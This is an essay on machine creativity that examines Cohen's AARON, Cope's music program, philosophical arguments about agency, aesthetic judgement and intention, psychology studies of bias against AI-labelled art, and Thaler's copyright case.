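Cohen began the program in about 1973 to find out how little a set of marks needs to work as an image. *What is an Image?* (1979) describes a version with about 300 rules, each of which told the program what to do under certain conditions. The rules relied on distinctions between figure and background, closed and open shapes, and the inside and outside of a shape. One rule, slightly simplified, made the next figure closed if the last one was open, the drawing already had a certain number of figures, enough of them were open and enough empty space was left. Other rules might then divide the closed figure, shade it or put something inside it.

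The rules worked at several levels. The highest determined how a drawing began and when it ended, lower levels governed finding space and developing the figures, and the lowest steered the pen. No level contained a plan of the finished drawing, and even a single line had no fixed path. The program chose where the line would start and end, and its direction at both points. It then steered the pen towards a temporary target and set a new one before the pen got there. Cohen compared this to turning off a main road into a narrow driveway, which a driver does by making constant small corrections. The lines therefore looked hand-drawn.

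Chance determined many details, but only within narrow limits. For example, when the program drew a closed loop, it gave the loop two sides 50% of the time and three sides 32% of the time. Cohen thought that human artists also leave things to chance once they have set a range in which any choice will do equally well.

AARON had no camera to view its drawings. Instead, it kept track of each one on a grid, in which each cell recorded what was there, such as part of a line or an unused space inside a closed figure. This was enough to stop it from drawing one figure across another. It kept no record of earlier drawings.

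Cohen (1995), in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, describes how the program came to draw people. In 1980 he studied the scribbles of young children and became interested in how a child's line at some point travels outwards and encloses the rest of the scribble. He then made AARON construct a simple core figure first and trace a line around it, and the shapes began to look much more like things. Later he gave it the positions of several points in the human body, measured from medical illustrations of the skeleton, and rules for working out which parts hide others. For example, if the left wrist is nearer the viewer than the elbow, the elbow is nearer than the shoulder, and the wrist is in front of the chest, the arm hides the torso and AARON must draw the arm first.

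AARON could therefore draw a woman with her arms folded although it had never been given a picture of one. Early systems that learned from photographs sometimes drew hands with as many as a dozen fingers, and Joanne McNeil contrasts these with the hands AARON drew. Objects in the photographs often hid some of the fingers, whereas Cohen had written the number of fingers into AARON's program.

Colour took him longer, because he could not put into words how he chose colours himself. He made progress in 1992, when he remembered telling his students for years that a colour's brightness matters more than its hue. He wrote rules for brightness, and AARON became what he called a modestly able colourist. He also built it a painting machine, which he showed at the Computer Museum in Boston in 1995. *The Robotic Artist* (Cohen and Cohen, 1995) describes a small robot arm that picked up cups and brushes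 and worked the taps on bottles of dye.

Cohen or a museum started the program. Cohen decided that it should make pictures and what kind, and he wrote the rules. But the state of the drawing determined which rules applied, so AARON settled part of how each picture was made, down to the path of each line, though it had nothing at stake.

### Whose drawings were they?

In the late 1970s AARON drew live at exhibitions in Kassel and Amsterdam, which had almost half a million visitors in total. Nearly everyone assumed at first that an artist had made the drawings earlier and fed them into the machine, like a roll into a player piano. When Cohen explained that nobody had, people began to talk about the machine as if it were a good-natured, witty artist. Some who had known Cohen's paintings in Europe said they recognised his hand in the drawings.

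This puzzled Cohen, who had not used his own paintings as a model and knew of nothing in the program that would give it a personality. The computer animator Larry Cuba was less surprised and, according to the Computer Arts Society, called AARON a "Harold Cohen simulator". The description was reasonable, since Cohen had taken the rules from his own knowledge of drawing. But a simulation of how someone draws can produce drawings that the person has never made or thought of. Cohen even looked forward to a posthumous exhibition of new works.

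Whose drawings they were is also a separate question from who drew them. Cohen mentions that Rubens sometimes painted only the heads and hands in a picture and left the clothes to one assistant and the landscape to another. We still call such a picture a Rubens. In the same way, AARON's drawings could be Cohen's works whether or not AARON was an agent in making them.

Cohen wrote in 1979 that AARON was not an artist and only took over some of an artist's functions. In Right Click Save, his son Paul Cohen, a computer scientist, quotes an even earlier essay by his father. In it, Harold Cohen said that if we judge creativity by the number of original images, the machine is extremely creative and he is "hopelessly outclassed". However, he thought an artist also keeps developing new ways of representing the world, while AARON only made legal moves in a game he had invented.

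In 1995 Cohen was still denying that AARON proved machines could be creative. He wrote that it proved they could do some of the things people had assumed would require creativity. But he had no patience with philosophers who settled the matter by definition, and he asked what AARON was making if it wasn't art. Sundararajan (2013), in *Mind, Machine, and Creativity*, says that he consistently rejected claims of machine creativity. That is true of AARON working alone, but by 2010 he was prepared to call his dialogue with the program a small example of machine creativity. When a new version could do all the drawing and colouring without him, he felt that the dialogue had suddenly ended, and he went through his worst personal crisis in many years.

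The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum considered AARON genuinely creative. He told WNYC that what we call a creative act is a behaviour that we observe. If he is right, whether AARON is creative doesn't depend on how its drawings came about.

### The argument that a creator must be an agent

Many psychologists define creativity as producing something both new and valuable. A snowflake can be both, since its pattern may be unique and beautiful, but hardly anyone would call a snowflake creative. The philosopher Berys Gaut makes the same point about a tree with an elegant and distinctive canopy. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes another of his examples before arguing against him. Someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. Gaut says this person has not been creative,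 because the painting was a matter of luck.

Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul, who are also philosophers, explain such cases by what we do when we call someone creative. Their argument has three steps:

1. To call a maker creative is to praise it.
2. Praise is appropriate only if the maker is responsible for what it did.
3. A maker is responsible only for what it does through its intentional agency.

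It follows that only intentional agents can be creative. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, an article for general readers, Stokes and Paul introduce an up-and-coming artist who makes pictures on request, then reveal that the artist is a program. They expect readers to still find the pictures serene or captivating, but to hesitate before calling the program creative.

The argument works well for the spilled paint, but that example shows only that accidents are not creative. AARON's drawings were not accidents, because Cohen had built a system that would reliably produce drawings of that kind. Yet AARON did not intend to produce them, at least on any strict account of intention. The example therefore does not settle whether AARON was creative, and the argument has to rely on the link with praise.

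That link is weaker than it looks, because we also praise things that are not responsible for anything. A guest may praise the wine without crediting it for its taste. Stokes and Paul can reply that the word "creative" gives credit as well as expressing approval. It does seem to do so when applied to people, just as the praise for Joyce Hatto's recordings gave her credit.

Another difficulty is that artists often do not know what they are going to make. A painter may begin with a patch of blue and no picture in mind. But she does intend to paint, and she can scrape the blue off if she dislikes it. The third step is therefore plausible only if the intention can be quite general, and much of the artist's responsibility may lie in what she decides to keep.

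### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues propose dropping intentional agency as a condition of creativity. They think this condition rests mainly on intuitions about how people use the word "creative", and that this usage has changed. To show the change, they counted uses of "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in Google's collection of digitised books from 1900 to 2022 and in a collection of online newspapers and magazines from 2010 to 2022. Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in the books from about 2017, and the news collection also showed a recent rise.

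They concede that a writer who uses the phrase "creative AI" may be denying that it exists. A more serious problem is that the phrase can mean either AI that is creative or AI for use in creative work, just as "medical AI" means AI for use in medicine. The counts do not separate the two meanings. They also end in 2022, before most people had used a language model. A better study would look at sentences such as "the program was creative" and check what their writers meant.

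Pearson and colleagues' own account does not depend on the counts. They start from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who compares creative systems to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When you strum it, the notes harmonise, and this is neither an accident nor something the guitar intends. Pearson and colleagues object that one good result could still be luck, and that a guitar keeps making the same sound. They think creativity is an *ability*. A creative system must be organised so that it could produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. We care about intentions because they are good evidence of this ability, but so are a long record of successes and the capacity to adapt to obstacles.

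*The Art of Self-Assembly* (Cohen, 2009) describes a version of AARON in a Pittsburgh science centre that replaced its picture with a substantially new one about every five minutes and was due to run for ten years. That would give AARON a record of about a million pictures, but all in much the same style. Pearson and colleagues say that mere rule-following does not seem creative because it tends to become repetitive. By their account, AARON probably had a modest degree of creativity.

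If creating does not require an agent, programs may be called creative, but we cannot infer from their creativity that they act. Pearson and colleagues are willing to call evolution creative too, though evolution is not a subject, and a creative program may be no more of an agent than evolution is.

### Purpose and flair

Another philosopher, Alice Helliwell, still links creativity to agency, but argues in *Creativity, Agency, and AI* (2025) that the reasons for requiring agency do not require intentional action. A system need only be an agent in a minimal sense, with behaviour directed at an end. This rightly excludes the snowflake and the spilled paint, but would include AARON, whose pen moved towards one target after another.

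However, a homing torpedo also moves towards a target, and nobody gives it credit for hitting the ship. Being directed at an end shows that a result was no accident, but does not make anything responsible for it. Helliwell's proposal is therefore a better reply to Gaut's example of the paints than to the argument from praise.

Gaut asks for more than the absence of accident. He says that a creative process must show "flair", and Helliwell (2026), in *Can AI Create with flair?*, divides this into four requirements:

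- a relevant purpose;
- some understanding or skill, as opposed to a mechanical search through every possibility;
- some judgement in applying any rules;
- an ability to evaluate the work.

Gaut doubts that computers can understand anything. Helliwell replies that skill is enough, since a great actor may be unable to explain how she acts. Helliwell argues that learned systems can have skill because they improve with practice, and that training gives them methods no programmer wrote down. In her view, they can meet all four requirements without being agents in the full sense.

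AARON does worse, although its drawings served an assigned purpose and it did not search mechanically through every possible drawing. It had not learned its skill, and chance rather than judgement settled whatever its rules left open. It also could not evaluate its work. Gaut mentions chimpanzees that go on adding paint until a trainer takes the paper away, so the trainer decides when the picture is finished. AARON stopped by itself, but only because certain conditions in its rules had been met, and it would have stopped even if the drawing had been a mess.

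### Asking a painting program "Why?"

Artists can usually say something about why they made a picture as they did. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) imagine questioning The Painting Fool, a program that Colton developed, supposing that it can talk and must tell the truth. A visitor asks why it painted her portrait in that way, and it replies that it had been reading a newspaper article, which put it into a simulated mood. It was reading the newspaper because its programmer had told it to, so that it would have an interesting story behind its pictures and therefore seem more creative.

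A later method lets a program generate its own colour preferences, so it can truthfully give them as its reason for choosing a colour. But if the visitor asks why it has these preferences, the answer must again cite the designer. Guckelsberger and colleagues conclude that such a program has no goals of its own, because its designer supplied the standards by which it selects what to do. They propose that a system could answer "why?" without citing its designer if its existence were precarious and it acted to preserve itself. This is close to the account of the bacterium as a system that must keep itself going. When something new threatened such a system, it would have to find a new response that worked, which they regard as a minimal form of creativity.

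The Painting Fool's later answers are a problem because they give someone else's reasons. Colton wanted the program to seem creative, but the program had no such wish. The answers also come to an end and bring in another person, but neither is a problem, because the same can be true of a human painter's answers. A portrait painter who loves the way light falls on faces may be unable to say why she loves it, and Anscombe allowed that a person can act intentionally for no particular reason. Cohen told WNYC that most artists follow rules somebody taught them, and a painter can say, "My teacher told me to start with the darks."

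A robot that had to keep itself going might give a reason of its own for looking for electricity. It is much harder to see what reason of its own it could give for painting a portrait. Guckelsberger and colleagues admit they have not yet explained how to get from their minimal creativity to human creativity. Besides, a purpose can be one's own without helping one survive, as with the amateur violinist.

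### Can a program judge its own pictures?

Most artists throw some of their work away. To do so, AARON would have needed a way to tell which drawings were worse, and Cohen saw no obvious way to provide one. A chess program can rate a move by whether it helps to win the game, but drawing has no such goal. Cohen later added that he could look at the images, while AARON had only the numbers that produced them, and those numbers did not describe what he saw.

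Learned systems have largely removed this second obstacle, because they can take a picture itself as input. In a *generative adversarial network*, for example, one network produces pictures and another, the *discriminator*, scores them. During training, the discriminator receives these pictures and real ones, such as photographs of paintings, and learns to tell them apart. Training also adjusts the first network to raise its scores. Helliwell counts this as evaluation, but the score measures how easily a picture could pass for one of the real ones, so a perfect imitation of a dull painting would score very highly.

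In 2017 Ahmed Elgammal and his colleagues changed the aim by giving their network a higher score if its pictures passed as art but did not fit clearly into any known style. That is closer to what we want from an artist, although it was the researchers who decided that departing from known styles was good.

Other systems learn a score from people's preferences. Researchers show people pairs of pictures and ask which one they prefer. A network, the *scorer*, then gives each picture a number. If picture A gets the score *a* and picture B gets *b*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

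1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

If pictures A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if by 2, about 88%. When the scores are equal and the person chooses A, training adjusts the scorer slightly to raise A's score relative to B's. After training on many thousands of choices, the scorer can score pictures that nobody has rated. An image generator can then make a hundred pictures and keep the one with the highest score, as AARON could have done in Pittsburgh if Cohen had added a scorer.

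The scorer only predicts what people will say about the pictures, because a score counts as right in training when it matches people's choices. A gallery assistant who has learned her employer's taste might also predict perfectly which of a hundred paintings he will like, yet think all of them hideous. Unlike the scorer, she has an opinion about the quality of each painting as well as about what he will say.

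A scorer might still be able to judge, since it responds to the picture itself and not to gossip about it, and people learn their taste from others too. But people can come to reject a standard they were taught, like the violinist who gives up slowing down before every cadence. Kant gives an example of this independence in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. A young poet is convinced that his poem is beautiful, whatever the public and his friends say, and changes his mind only years later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement. When a scorer's ratings differ from the public's, its designers will normally treat this as an error and retrain it.

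Harold Cohen's final view was that AARON lacked the ability to change its own criteria. He wrote in 1999 that this ability, rather than the ability to change its own code, was the limit on a program's creativity. Cohen himself grew dissatisfied with abstract shapes and then with uncoloured drawings, and changed AARON accordingly. Paul Cohen wrote in Right Click Save that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet built a program that was creative in this sense.

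Language models that accept pictures can now at least give reasons for their assessments. A model might respond, for example, that a red patch in the corner spoils the balance of a painting. Researchers could remove the patch and ask again. If the assessment stays the same, the patch was not the reason. They could then tell the model that most visitors love the original painting. If the assessment immediately changes, the model is probably predicting what people want to hear. A model that passed both tests would have a better claim to be judging, and a stronger one still if it later revised its standards because of something it had found in the pictures.

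## Music by David Cope's program: can a machine's output be judged aesthetically?

AARON could not tell which of its drawings were good, but visitors to its exhibitions thought they could. An *aesthetic judgement* is an assessment of something's qualities, such as beauty, expressiveness or good craftsmanship, based on attending to it. Some philosophers think that when we judge a work of art, we are judging what somebody did. If they are right, it is unclear what we could be judging in a work that was not made by a subject.

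Music by the American composer David Cope's program is a good test of this idea. Expert listeners mistook it for Bach or Chopin, and some were dismayed to learn that it came from a program.

### How the program composed

In *Experiments in Musical Intelligence*, Cope traces the program of that name to a composer's block in 1981. He wanted software that modeled his style and could suggest the next note, or the next ten bars, of whatever he was writing. But he knew too little about his own style to program it, so he began with classical composers.

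The first version of Cope's program followed rules for moving several voices from chord to chord. Most of its music was correct but lifeless, and every new style required new rules. Cope therefore gave the program a collection of a composer's works and had it recombine fragments of them.

The method is easiest to follow in four-part hymns, of which Bach harmonised hundreds. The program cuts the hymns into single beats and records, for each beat, the four notes that start the next one. Suppose one beat has the notes C, G, E and C, from the bass up, and Bach went on to B, G, F and D. The program finds another beat that starts with B, G, F and D, perhaps from a different hymn, and uses it next. That beat leads to four more notes, and the program searches again. At every join, the voices move as Bach once moved them, although he never put those two beats together.

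Even when the fragments join well, the music could still wander. Hofstadter's *Sounds Like Bach* compares the method to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece must fit its neighbours and its picture must make sense in that part of the puzzle. The program therefore puts each fragment roughly where it was in the original, so that the ending of a new piece comes from the ending of an old one. It also looks for *signatures*, patterns that recur in several works by one composer, and keeps them whole because they do much to make a style recognisable.

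Composing from ready-made fragments is an old idea. In the 1790s publishers sold a game under Mozart's name in which players threw dice to choose each bar of a waltz from a table. Whoever wrote that table made the bars interchangeable. Bach did not write his hymns that way, so Cope's program had to determine which beats could follow which.

Cope started the program, decided what kind of piece it should produce, and chose which works it drew on and which results people heard. Within his rules, the program selected each next fragment. It had nothing at stake. Cope told Radiolab (2010) that there was nothing intelligent about it, and that he could have done the same work himself in ten years.

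### The concert in Oregon

In October 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces to an audience at the University of Oregon. One was by Bach, one by Cope's program, and one by her husband, Steven Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The listeners had to say which was which.

Johnson (1997), in *Music by the numbers*, reports that listeners thought the computer had written Larson's piece and Bach had written the computer's. Larson was disappointed, though the second mistake consoled him a little. He said it was "very disconcerting" that a computer program could dupe people.

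This was a single concert with one piece from each source, and Johnson gives no vote counts. Kerner presumably knew which piece was her husband's, which may have affected how she played it. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who presided over the contest, has run similar tests at many of his lectures. Usually about two thirds of the audience pick out the genuine Bach, so the program did unusually well in Oregon. But training evidently does not protect listeners from such mistakes, since at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester nearly all the teachers of composition and theory took a mazurka by the program for Chopin, and the real Chopin for the computer's work.

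The program was better at details than at whole pieces. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of its music sounded like Bach, but that after twenty or thirty seconds it no longer made sense. This is to be expected, since Bach supplied the small steps but not the overall plan. Because the program looks for recurring patterns, it is also likely to miss what a composer does only once. The pianist Linda Burman-Hall, who performed a Mozart-style concerto by the program, thought the program less successful with unpredictable composers such as Bach's son Carl Philipp Emanuel, in whose music she hears "second thoughts" and remorse.

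### Hofstadter's three worries

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that a machine would have to make its own way through the world, and feel joy and loneliness, before it could compose like Chopin or Bach. In 1995 he came across a mazurka by Cope's program and played it several times on his piano. It seemed slightly nostalgic to him, even a bit Polish, and he could find nothing plagiarised in it. He wondered how emotional music could come from a program that had never heard a note.

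He considered three explanations and hated all of them: Chopin was shallower than he had thought, or music was, or the human mind was. He had long believed that people are machines of a kind, but he could not bear the idea that a machine thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain could produce the music that moved him most.

But the nostalgia in the music came from Chopin, whose mazurkas the program had stored. If somebody skilfully rearranged the sentences in a widow's letters, the result might well move a reader, but we would not conclude that grief is simple.

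Hofstadter saw this, and told Johnson that his only comfort was that the program could not generate a style of its own. He then asked to what extent all composers work by recombining phrases they have heard. Cope thinks all composers work this way. He writes that every great book in English recombines the same twenty-six letters, and that most great works of Western music recombine the same twelve notes.

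The comparison with letters is misleading. A writer who takes a single letter from Shakespeare takes nothing of his, but a program that takes a beat from a Bach hymn takes something of Bach's, though less than a writer would take with a whole line of Shakespeare. Chopin drew on Polish dances and Italian opera to make a new style, whereas Cope designed his program to stay within someone else's.

### Honeycombs and nightingales

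Kant gives the classic reason for denying that such music is art. In section 43 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, he says that we should call something art only if somebody produced it freely, by a choice based on reason. People call a honeycomb a work of art only by analogy, because bees do not deliberate. If we do regard it as art, Kant adds, we must credit it to the bees' creator.

On this view, the program's music is not art by the program. It might still be art by Cope, who deliberated for years. We can also find a honeycomb beautiful without calling it art. In section 16, Kant's examples of beauty include flowers, hummingbirds, seashells, the patterns on wallpaper and all music without words. For him, a judgement of beauty expresses a pleasure we feel when something sets our imagination and understanding to work freely. We can feel that pleasure without knowing who made the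 thing, or whether anyone did. The mazurka that Hofstadter played has no words, so Kant's account allows us to judge it beautiful.

In section 42 Kant tells a story that seems to count against the program's music in a different way. An innkeeper has no nightingale to entertain his guests, so he hides a boy in the bushes who can imitate one with a reed. The guests are enchanted, but Kant says that once people discover such a trick, nobody can listen to the song for long.

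Kant's story of the boy imitating a nightingale does not show that a song needs a subject behind it, because the boy is a subject. He has purposes of his own and is performing for an audience, and the guests lose interest because they find a person where they expected a bird. Kant uses the story to explain why we care about natural beauty in particular. Elsewhere in the book he observes that an exact human imitation of a nightingale strikes us as tasteless. He suspects that we confuse the beauty of the bird's song with our sympathy for a cheerful little creature.

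Cope has watched his own listeners react rather like the innkeeper's guests. When they assume that a person wrote the music, they are visibly moved, describe their emotions and speculate about what the composer was trying to say. When he tells them that a program wrote it, they will not admit that they were moved. Cope concludes that the meaning of music comes largely from the listener.

Cope's listeners are wrong to say the music no longer counts as having moved them, since it did move them. But they are right to give up their belief that somebody was telling them something, or at least to ask who it could have been.

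### Judging what somebody achieved

Several modern philosophers argue that appreciating art is always partly appreciating an achievement. Denis Dutton made this case in a 1979 article about forgery. If we marvel at a pianist's speed on a recording and then learn that an engineer sped up the tape, the music sounds as exciting as before, but the pianist never played that fast. Dutton thinks every work of art is a performance in this sense, so we misunderstand a painting if we are wrong about what the painter did. David Davies (not the Stephen Davies who compared thin and thick musical works) goes further in *Art as Performance* (2004). He argues that the work of art is the artist's activity, which we appreciate by attending to the canvas or score.

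The case of the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren shows why this is attractive. In 1937 a leading expert declared *The Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer. In 1945 Van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. The canvas had not changed, but nobody could still admire it as a seventeenth-century painter's achievement.

The Oregon listeners made the same kind of mistake when they took the program's piece for Bach's, and they would also have made it if they had taken Larson's piece for Bach's. Bach worked out how to write such music. Larson, who had Bach's examples to learn from, showed that he had mastered the style, which is a considerable but smaller feat. So when people think less of the program's piece after learning where it came from, part of the reason may be that it is an imitation, whoever or whatever made it. Hofstadter found it close to blasphemous that Cope called a piece by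 the program "Prokofiev's tenth sonata". Prokofiev died before finishing a tenth sonata, and neither a machine nor another composer could achieve that for him.

Cope thinks it matters that the imitator is a machine. He told Radiolab that people could probably have accepted the music if he had written it himself, because they could have said he was good at that sort of thing. Dutton could agree, since people would then be praising Cope's skill at composing.

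Judging the mazurka as an achievement makes sense only if somebody achieved something in producing it, and Cope had spent years finding out which features of a style a program must preserve. He says that the music our algorithms compose is as much ours as the music from our greatest personal inspirations. This is a slight overstatement, because he did not choose the notes of any particular mazurka. He deserves credit for the method and for picking out the good results, and Chopin deserves credit for the beauties that the program took from him. To divide the credit, a critic would have to compare the piece with its sources phrase by phrase.

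Cope both wrote and used his program. With today's image generators, the programmer and the user are different people, so it is harder to say what the user achieved. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* starts from a traditional division of an artist's work into vision, planning and execution. Someone who describes a picture to an image generator supplies at least part of the vision. The machine executes it, and the user can skip most of the planning because she need not know anything about composition. In 2022 a picture made with Midjourney won first place in the digital category of an American state's art competition. Critics asked whether the man who entered it deserved the prize if he had only typed in a description. The answer depends on what else he did, since some users spend a long time on their descriptions and then repaint parts of the picture by hand.

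### Does the maker's intention matter?

The literary scholars W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley rejected this way of judging in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946). They wrote that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging" whether a literary work succeeds. Colton, Cook and colleagues quote this passage when discussing creative software in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought we should judge a poem as we judge a pudding or a machine, by whether it works. We can judge the program's music the same way, as Hofstadter did when he complained that it stopped making sense after half a minute.

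Wimsatt and Beardsley granted that a poem's words come from an author's mind. They denied only that the author's intention is the standard for judging the poem. In 1970 Beardsley went further and argued that a text can have a meaning even if nobody meant it. His examples included a misprint and a poem by a computer. A reader who laughs at the misprint "police farce" understands the phrase, although nobody intended it.

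Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels objected to this in 1982. They imagined someone who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand and then sees a wave leave the second stanza behind. If the finder becomes convinced that no one wrote the stanzas, Knapp and Michaels say, the marks turn out only to resemble words.

This seems too strict, since the finder could still read the stanza aloud, translate it into French and notice that it rhymes. Her only mistake would be to think that somebody was mourning in it. The objection is also weaker against Cope's program than against a program that writes poems, because a mazurka can be graceful or clumsy without stating anything.

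### Beauty, expression and achievement

The argument that nobody can judge a machine's output aesthetically therefore conflates several kinds of judgement. A listener can judge the program's mazurka beautiful or well put together even if no subject made it, just as she can judge a landscape or a shell.

A listener who calls the program's mazurka nostalgic may mean that it has a nostalgic character, which doesn't require anyone to be nostalgic. The philosopher Peter Kivy pointed out in 1980 that a St Bernard's face looks sad whatever the dog is feeling. But she may mean that somebody is expressing nostalgia through the music, and then there must be a person who feels it or is at least conveying it. Hofstadter always took pieces of music as "direct soul-to-soul messages", which explains why the mazurka upset him more than it upset his audiences.

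Selfridge-Field (2023) reports that at a 1997 Stanford symposium on the program, Hofstadter held that computers cannot put feelings into music, and Cope answered that the feelings come from the performers. Performers can add some feeling, but if a pianist plays a jolly piece and a nostalgic one in the same evening, her own feelings do not explain the difference between them. That difference must come partly from the notes, and in the program's mazurkas the notes came from Chopin.

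If our listener calls the mazurka a remarkable achievement, she implies that somebody achieved it. That could be Cope or Chopin, so even this judgement does not require the program to be a subject. She would be mistaken only if she credited the program with a composer's achievement and the program was not capable of one.

### Can people tell who made it?

Researchers have since repeated the Oregon contest on a much larger scale. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published two experiments on poetry. In the first, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous English-language poet and five imitations of that poet by ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers used the first poems the model produced, without selecting good ones. Participants identified 46.6% of the poems correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

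In the second experiment, 696 other participants rated poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and tended to prefer the imitations. Porter and Machery think the imitations are easier to understand. Readers who found a real poem confusing took their confusion as a sign that a machine had written it, and assumed that humans had written the poems they enjoyed. So the ratings don't show that the model wrote better poems than T. S. Eliot. Most participants had little experience with poetry, and a difficult poem may reward closer reading than they gave it.

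A more recent survey suggests that people are no better at recognising machine-made songs. In November 2025 the streaming company Deezer reported that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed to identify which of three tracks were entirely AI-generated. About 80% wanted streaming services to label such music clearly. Deezer had an interest in the result because it had already begun to label AI music, but the figures suggest that many people want to know who made a song even if they cannot hear the difference.

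In two studies of pictures, most of people's apparent skill at recognising human art was a tendency to answer "human". Farkas cites both in a student thesis, *Do we look longer at more beautiful art*. In one, participants correctly identified 65% of the human works but only 40% of the AI works, so they also called 60% of the AI works human. If they saw equal numbers of each, they were right about 52% of the time, little better than chance. In the other study, the figures were 68% and 43%.

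Colton and colleagues object to blind tests for a different reason. They argue that people judge a work's worth partly by how its maker worked, and that blind tests remove this information. Such tests can show whether a poem or a tune pleases people, but not whether it is an achievement, because that depends on how it was made, as it did with van Meegeren's canvas.

### What a label changes

To find out how much such information matters, psychologists show people the same work with different labels. Daniel Shank and colleagues did this with music in 2023. Telling participants that an AI had composed electronic music made no difference to how much they liked it, but they liked classical excerpts less if they thought an AI had composed them. Shank and colleagues suggest that electronic music already sounds as if a machine might have made it.

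PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are labeled as AI-made* (2023) describes four experiments from the same year. Participants reported less awe at a piece of music or a painting if it was labeled as AI-made. In the third experiment, AI had made both paintings, and only people who strongly believed that creativity is a human quality gave a lower rating to the one labeled as AI-made.

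Labels also affect how people see work made only partly by a machine. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that on average people valued art by a human working with an AI program less than art by a human alone, but more than art by AI alone.

By 2025 there were enough such experiments for a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies. Alwin de Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* covers experiments that appeared between January 2017 and September 2024. Some compared pictures labelled as AI-made with pictures labelled as human-made, and others used pictures with no label for comparison, as PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness* explains. De Rooij sorted the results by what the participants had rated:

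| What participants rated | Studies | Effects measured | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory qualities | 6 | 16 | small, negative |
| Emotion and value | 27 | 94 | small, negative |
| Knowledge and meaning | 26 | 49 | moderate, negative |

Psychologists conventionally call a difference between two groups small if it is about 0.2 *standard deviations*, a measure of how much people's ratings vary, and moderate if it is about 0.5. Suppose we pick at random one person who saw the human label and one who saw the AI label. If the label made no difference, the first would give the higher rating 50% of the time. With a small effect this rises to about 56%, and with a moderate one to about 64%. So the label changes the average, but many people who think a machine made the picture still give it a higher rating than others who think a human made it.

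The effect also varied with the participants' age and the style of the art, and much of the variation between studies remained unexplained. De Rooij therefore doubts that the bias is a fixed part of how people respond to AI art. The bias has been harder to reduce with writing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants between 2023 and 2024. Ratings of creative writing fell by about 6% on average when participants believed that AI had produced it, and they found few ways to reduce the effect.

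### Prejudice or a reasonable response?

Whether the label effect is a prejudice depends on what people were rating. If a red looks duller to someone because she thinks a machine chose it, she is mistaken, since who chose a colour doesn't affect how dull it is. The meta-analysis found a small effect of this kind, based on only six studies.

Meaning is different, because a picture of an empty chair may be about the painter's dead brother if a painter made it, and viewers would be sensible to look for less of that kind of meaning in a program's picture. The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art but it's complicated* describes a study in which all the pictures were made by AI. Participants were more likely to believe there was a story behind a picture, and to value that story, if they thought a human had made it. The labels had misled them, but they responded sensibly to the information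 they had. The largest effect in the meta-analysis was on meaning, which fits this explanation.

Evidence from the brain does not settle the matter. *Neural correlates of evaluative bias against artificial intelligence* (2025) reports more activity in the right angular gyrus when people looked at works labelled as human-made. It suggests that this may indicate deeper processing of meaning and emotion, and treats the result as further evidence of bias. But people who reasonably look harder for meaning in a person's work would presumably show a similar difference.

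Only people who regard creativity as human gave lower ratings to the painting labelled as AI-made, and it is unclear why. They may dislike machines, or they may have a principled reason. Someone who agrees with Stokes and Paul that only an intentional agent can be creative ought to call the painting less creative. They could also reasonably feel less awe, since awe at a work is often partly awe at what somebody managed to do. A lower rating for beauty would be harder to defend.

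Part of the difference may also arise because people flatter human artists. Colton and colleagues think that people who know nothing about an artist make up a favourable story, such as a painter in a Paris garret who sells pictures to pay for meals. They cannot easily do this for a program. If so, some of the gap between the two labels is undeserved credit for the human. Comparisons with unlabelled pictures do not solve this problem, because people normally assume that a person made them.

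A third label would help test whether people mark a picture down because there is no subject behind it. Polished agate often has bands of colour that look like an abstract landscape. Researchers could show everyone the same photograph of such a stone, telling some people it was a painting, others that a program had generated it, and the rest that it was agate. A stone has no life story and achieves nothing, so people who mark the picture down for lack of a subject should treat the stone and the program alike. If they found it beautiful as a stone but not as the output of a program, the missing subject could not explain the difference. They might feel that the program was passing itself off as a painter, as the boy in the bushes passed himself off as a nightingale, or they might be prejudiced against machines.

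## Stephen Thaler's machines in court: whom the law names as author, inventor or wrongdoer

In the psychologists' experiments, people rated a picture slightly lower if they thought a machine had made it. A picture can be denied copyright if its application to the US Copyright Office says that a machine made it. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, deliberately said so on his. For several years he asked patent and copyright offices around the world to name his programs as inventors and authors, and himself as the owner of what they produced. He lost almost everywhere, but the courts that ruled against him decided much less about machines than one might expect.

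### "A Recent Entrance to Paradise"

*A Recent Entrance to Paradise* is a picture of railway tracks and a tunnel overgrown with plants. In the copyright application, Thaler named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it because no human had created it. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington did the same in March 2025.

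Judge Millett (2025), writing for the appeals court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concluded that the Copyright Act of 1976 as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. The Act does not define "author", so she looked at its other provisions about authors. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, some rights go to a widow, widower or children. Authors sign documents and have nationalities, and two authors produce a joint work only if they intend to combine their contributions. Machines appear in the Act only as tools.

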